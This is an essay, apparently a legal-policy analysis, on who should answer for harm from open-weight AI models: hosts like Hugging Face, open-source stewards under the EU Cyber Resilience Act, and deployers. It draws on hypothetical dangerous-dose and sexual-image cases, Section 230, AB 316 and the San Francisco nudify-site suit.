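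| | Why an injured person can find it | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Host | It runs a public website | Who uploads, what the files contain, what their pages disclose, and complaints |
| Steward | It has usually registered as a company or foundation so that it can hold money and sign contracts | What its own project releases, and how the project handles reports |
| Deployer | It advertises and takes payments | The finished product, including its filters and its answers |

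The largest host, Hugging Face, also has a wealthy buyer. Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia had agreed in September to buy it for about $12.9 billion. That makes Hugging Face tempting to sue, but it isn't evidence of carelessness. If Erin's file was one of the site's three million models and nobody had complained about it, Hugging Face had no particular reason to look at it.

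Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting site GitHub, divides the work in a similar way. To prevent sexual images of people who haven't consented, developers can screen their training data, modifiers can add filters, hosts can remove models tailored to making them, and app makers can detect and report abuse. It adds that a host that runs models on its own computers may have much the same powers as an app maker. Hugging Face runs models this way through Spaces, tools that people can use in a web browser without downloading anything.

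### Food banks, blood banks and code banks

Choi argues that people who give away code should still take reasonable care, but thinks the stronger claim is against the sites that host it. Choi calls these sites "code banks" because, like food banks or blood banks, they collect donations from many people and pass them on. Like a food bank, a host can't check how every donation was made, but it can reject those with obvious defects.

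Blood is the closer comparison. People who caught hepatitis from a transfusion rarely sued the donor, who probably couldn't have paid. They sued the blood bank, which could screen donors and test blood. Many states protected blood banks from strict liability but still required them to take care. Choi cites some critics who think this protection slowed the adoption of safer methods. A cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma existed by the late 1960s but was not in common use until the early 1980s.

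Choi would give a site its own duty of care and hold it liable only if it carelessly failed to do its part, not for every mistake its users make. That duty could include checking uploaders' identities, scanning files for known weaknesses and listing the components of each program. Sites could also have to warn people when a project's maintainers seem to have left, since about 18% of open-source projects stop being maintained in a given year. Large commercial sites could face a higher standard than individual volunteers. Anyone who refused to identify themselves could still publish on a site of their own.

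The attack on the compression tool XZ Utils shows why Choi puts identity checks first. Someone using the name JiaT75 spent more than two years winning the trust of the tool's only maintainer, then added a secret way to break into other people's computers. Bo isn't an attacker, and a passport check would not make the blunter model safer, but it would help the user recover Bo's share of the loss. People may also be more careful if they know a court could find them.

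### Which checks suit model weights

According to the Australian eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*, some model files can contain programs as well as weights, and a security company already scans Hugging Face's models for malicious code and shows the results before people download anything. The scan doesn't test a model's answers, so a model that passes can still recommend a fatal dose.

A list of components is more useful. For a model, this would be a list of its parents, which uploaders often leave out. A host has the weights of most of the likely parents, so it can compare them with the uploaded file instead of relying on the uploader. It could then label Erin's file as a probable descendant of a medical model and a blunter one. The label could be wrong, so the host should say how confident it is and let Erin correct it.

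A host could also test how models behave. The main obstacle would be deciding what to ask a model that might give medical advice, write code or play a character, and then judging the answers. Computing would be a smaller obstacle. Hugging Face gained about 530,000 models in the first seven months of 2026, or 2,500 a day. If all of them were as large as Alder's, asking each a thousand questions would take about 2.5×10^20 operations a day, which is two and a half times what Bo used for one fine-tune. Most models are much smaller.

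Choi suggests stricter requirements for projects that many people depend on. Since 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories account for almost all downloads, a host could concentrate on about 45,000 models. But the host might then miss Erin's file. If only 50 people download it and Fenn is one of them, the file looks unimportant, even though Fenn's app puts it in front of 100,000 customers.

| Check | Would it help with the dangerous dose? | Would it help with the sexual image model? |
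|---|---|---|
| Uploader's identity | Only after the injury, by leading the user to Bo, Cleo or Erin | Yes, it might deter or identify the person who tuned it |
| Scan for malicious code | No | No |
| List of parent models | Yes, if Fenn saw that the parents were a medical model and a blunt one | Sometimes, if a parent is a model the host has already banned |
| Standard safety questions | Yes, if some were about doses | Yes, if the host tests for such images |
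| Notice that nobody has reported any tests | Yes, if Fenn acted on it | No, because an abuser wouldn't care |

Of these, the notice seems to offer the most benefit for the effort where accidents are concerned. It takes almost no work, and Fenn would then find it hard to say later that it had assumed someone else had tested the model.

### What model hosts require now

Hosts' current rules mostly target deliberate abuse, and they differ on models of real people:

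| Host | Rule | What it may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | No models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness | Also bans harmless parody |
| Hugging Face | No sexual content made without explicit consent | Doesn't expressly ban a model of a real person, which may make sexual pictures only when someone asks |
| GitHub | No projects that are for making sexual images of people without consent, or that encourage it | Depends on a judgment about each project's purpose |

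Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned content depicting real people in May 2025, citing new laws and pressure from its payment processors (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Hugging Face says its policy centres on consent, including people's consent to how others represent their identity (*Announcing our new Community Policy*). According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face uploaders must first reduce the risk of misuse if their content could help generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material (*Hugging Face Content Policy*). GitHub says it considers a project's context, including how its makers have configured and marketed it (*Synthetic media and AI tools*).

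A rule does little if the host doesn't enforce it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site that were openly labelled in their file names as tools for making pornographic pictures of female celebrities. In July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face with a six-word request to make a woman topless. According to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, seven complied, and only 3% of the tools AI Forensics audited had any moderation. These tools were Spaces, so the host could have switched them off. France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

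The people who make models often support the rules but don't know how to follow them. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 Americans who make and share image models, nearly all as a hobby. Twelve agreed that sites must act firmly against models that can cause serious harm. Seven opposed strict rules. They didn't want their models to cause harm either, but they couldn't be confident a model was safe when they hadn't trained the original and couldn't see what people later did with it. One had come across harmful models while combining other people's work, and now tests a model before using it. Another makes football memes from pictures of players and thought a ban on models of real people was unfair.

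These interviews can't show how common such views are, and people tend to describe themselves as responsible when a researcher asks. But the interviews suggest that some creators would use a standard test if a host supplied one. Cleo might well have run a set of questions about doses if the upload page had included a button to do so.

### Moving to another site

When Civitai deleted its models of real people, some of its users organized to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. The uploaders had given them dull names such as "Test model", and ran a separate website where people could look up what each file really was.

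Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without a supervised alternative drives people to places where nobody is watching. Private chat servers are one such place. Of the 19 creators Kang and colleagues interviewed, 12 shared models on private Discord servers, and six of those 12 listed no other site.

The objection is valid but easy to overstate. 404 Media found copies of at most about a tenth of the 50,000 or more models of real people that Civitai had deleted, though others may have been posted elsewhere. Anyone looking for a copy also had to know about the separate website. Another large site, Tensor.Art, soon restricted similar models under the same pressure from payment companies (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

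Hosts could also make copying harder. The archive's website identified each model by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, and a host could refuse any file whose hash is on a shared list of banned models. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so determined uploaders would get round this, and the host would then have to compare the weights themselves. The objection is much weaker for accidents, because Erin isn't hiding and probably wouldn't move to an obscure site to avoid filling in a form.

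### Free expression, anonymity and cost

American courts accept that publishing code can be speech, but Choi finds that most have given it only limited protection because people mainly value a program for what it does. The same seems true of weights, which people use but don't read. Choi would limit a host's duties to practical safeguards and factual labels, so that a court could not tell it which opinions to carry. Choi would also give academic work a safe harbour, perhaps on separate sites that label the code as for research only.

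Identity checks are harder to defend, because someone living under an authoritarian government may have a good reason to publish a model anonymously. The US Supreme Court has protected anonymity mainly for people who face threats or reprisals, and in 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their major donors to the state. Choi thinks publishing code is different from donating money, because bad code can endanger the public and there is good evidence that identity checks would prevent some attacks.

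As a compromise, a host could keep uploaders' names private and reveal one only when a court has evidence against a particular file. This resembles how courts have treated requests for blood donors' names. In 1987, Florida's highest court refused to let a man with AIDS obtain the names of 51 donors, but in 1991 Washington's allowed a similar request that concerned a single donor. Bo could then stay pseudonymous in public, but the host would still have to store millions of people's identity documents securely, and a leak could do serious harm. Checking identities only for models that reach a certain number of downloads would reduce that risk.

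Cost matters most for small hosts. A volunteer who runs a site with 200 models can't do what a company worth billions can, and if the law required the same of both, the large company would soon have fewer competitors. A standard of reasonable care already takes resources into account to some extent, but small hosts would need clear written rules because they can't afford to go to court to learn what counts as reasonable.

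### Section 230

An American court might dismiss a user's lawsuit against a host even if the host was careless. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post there. For most of its history, it has blocked nearly all such claims. It doesn't apply to intellectual property claims or federal crimes, or protect a site that helped to create the material.

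Courts have recently allowed more claims about a site's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of young men who died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat. The app had a filter that displayed the user's speed, and the parents said the filter encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let the claim continue because it was about the filter, not anything a user had posted.

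Section 230 will probably block a claim by Fenn's user that the host should have deleted Erin's file. A file of numbers does look like "information", though the user could argue that weights aren't the kind the statute protects. The user would have a better chance if Cleo had made the merge with a tool on the host's own site, such as the one Civitai has offered for combining two uploaded models. A claim that the tool should have warned people to test the result is about the host's design, as in *Lemmon*.

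Courts have mostly held that Section 230 blocks claims over a site's failure to verify its users' identities. Choi thinks that a site distributing working code from anonymous strangers might be treated differently, but calls the question unsettled. Section 230 also overrides state laws that conflict with it, so a state that adopted Choi's proposal might find that its courts couldn't enforce much of it. Congress could avoid that conflict by enacting the proposal as federal law.

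Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required many sites to respond to a valid request within 48 hours by removing sexual images of people who didn't consent. But a model that can make such images is not itself an image, so it can stay online after a victim has the picture removed.

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material that a user has stored unless it knows about the material, for example from a complaint, and fails to act quickly. Governments may not make hosts monitor everything they store. These rules work fairly well for a model built for abuse. They are less useful in the case of the dangerous dose, because a medical model that makes mistakes is not obviously illegal, and a complaint about it might not oblige the host to act.

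### The open-source software steward

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, created a legal category called the open-source software steward. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to the development of specific free and open-source software intended for commercial use and helps keep it viable. A foundation that supports a widely used programming language is a likely example.

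A manufacturer has to assess its product's security risks, show that it meets the Act's requirements and provide security updates. A steward's duties are much lighter:

- It must have a written policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of security weaknesses.
- It must cooperate with the authorities.
- It must report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in the development, and serious incidents that affect the systems it provides for that work.

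The authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules. The Act's reporting rules began to apply on 11 September 2026. Most of its other rules, including the duty to have a security policy, apply from 11 December 2027.

A steward supports specific projects, so Hugging Face isn't a steward of everything it stores. According to the Act's preamble, merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as putting it on the market. If Alder released its model as part of its business, it would not be a steward, since it would be closer to a manufacturer. The chain from Bo to Erin has no steward.

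Tern, the community that votes on which merges to publish, is a better candidate for steward. It supports particular models, and companies like Fenn use them. It might have to register first, since a steward must be a legal person. The Act's definition of open-source software also may not cover weights alone. Finally, the Act deals with security weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and a model can give an honest user a dangerously wrong dose without any attack.

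A similar role for models would therefore need to cover more. A model steward could publish a policy on testing, give people an address for reporting dangerous answers, pass reports on to anyone known to have built on the model, and say when it stops maintaining a release. Tern could probably do all of this with volunteers, and Dev would have had a proper place to send the warning about the untested merge.

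If only organized groups had duties, groups might avoid organizing. The lack of fines reduces this risk, and so would a rule that treats a steward's compliance with its own policy as some evidence of reasonable care if somebody sues. The steward shouldn't have complete immunity, though. A steward that ignores ten reports of dangerous doses has done worse than a hobbyist who received none.

### The case for making the deployer answer first

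Fenn chose to sell health advice, could test the finished app and earned money from it. It can also buy insurance. Suppose Fenn has 100,000 customers and its insurer expects one $1 million injury every five years. The expected cost is $200,000 a year, or $2 per customer, which Fenn can add to the price. If $50,000 of testing a year would halve the risk, it would cut the expected cost by $100,000 a year, so Fenn has a reason to pay for the testing.

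The user could collect from Fenn without investigating how the model was made, and Fenn would then have to recover the others' shares. Fenn can trace the others more easily than the user can because it has the file and knows where the file came from.

This approach has some official support. Choi quotes the US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which said that responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer of a component in a commercial product. But Choi thinks it is impractical to put the whole burden on the companies that sell software, since they can't inspect every free component they use. That objection is weaker in the case of the dangerous dose, because Fenn could have tested the app by asking it about medicines, even though it couldn't have understood the weights by inspecting them.

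Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Fenn therefore can't use that defence in a California court.

The wording of AB 316 covers Alder, Bo and Cleo as well as Fenn, so it does not make the deployer answer first. A host that only stores files may fall outside it, because storing a model may not count as having "used" it. The law leaves every other defence in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Fenn could still argue that Cleo's merge caused the dangerous dose and that Cleo should bear most of the loss. The user still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability.

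### San Francisco's suit against "nudify" sites

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued deployers in a case like that of the image model. The defendants operated 16 websites that turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The city relied on California's unfair competition law, which let it sue over breaches of other laws, including those against sexual deepfakes. The city did not sue the developers of the image models or the sites that host them.

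The operators were easier to identify than an anonymous modifier because they ran websites and sold a service. But the city didn't know all of their names, and some of the operators it could name were in Estonia or the United Kingdom. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one company, Briver, had agreed to stop and to pay $100,000.

That is useful, but the penalty does not compensate the people in the pictures. Closing a site also leaves the software behind it in circulation, as happened when a court ordered Ooki DAO's website offline. Nine of the biggest such services were still online on 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban on them took effect, according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*.

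### When the deployer isn't enough

A deployer may not know where its model came from, or may not disclose it. In March 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A developer found the original model's name within hours by intercepting the tool's network traffic (VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*). Cursor then confirmed the model's origin and said that about a quarter of the computing used to produce the final model had gone into Kimi K2.5 (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026)). It later described the process in a paper and used the same method for Composer 2.5 (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*).

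The reports were right, although Composer 2 was much more than a renamed copy. If Cursor's figure is accurate, it took three times as much computing as the original model, which is nine times the European Commission's indicative threshold for becoming the provider of a new model. Cursor knew which model it had built on, but its customers didn't. A rule that makes the deployer answer first protects people in this position, because they can claim for harm without knowing which model that was.

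The rule is harsher on a deployer that wasn't told how its model was made. Fenn can test a model's answers about doses without knowing its parent models, but tests can miss a rare fault. Suppose Bo's training left a fault that appears only when someone mentions an obscure brand of medicine, which happens in one question out of 100,000. A test with a thousand questions has about a 1% chance of finding it. If Fenn's customers ask a million questions a year, about ten of them will get the dangerous answer. Fenn would have a good defence to a negligence claim, but perhaps not to a product liability claim. Holding Fenn liable seems acceptable if it can insure against such claims, since the user had even less chance of finding the fault.

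The problem is bigger if Fenn has no assets. A company with $20,000 and no insurance can sell health advice to thousands of people, but it can't pay $1 million in damages, even if it is first in line to pay. The law could require insurance for health apps, as it does for drivers. It should also let the user sue Alder or Cleo at the same time as Fenn, because someone with a serious injury shouldn't have to spend three years winning a judgment that Fenn can't pay before starting another case.

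Sometimes there is no separate deployer. A person who downloads Erin's file and uses it at home to ask about a medicine has nobody like Fenn to sue. Someone who runs the image model on a private computer to make pictures of a former partner is both the deployer and the abuser, and the victim may never learn which model made them. Host duties matter most in these cases, because the host may be the only identifiable organization that could have warned the user or refused to supply the abuser.
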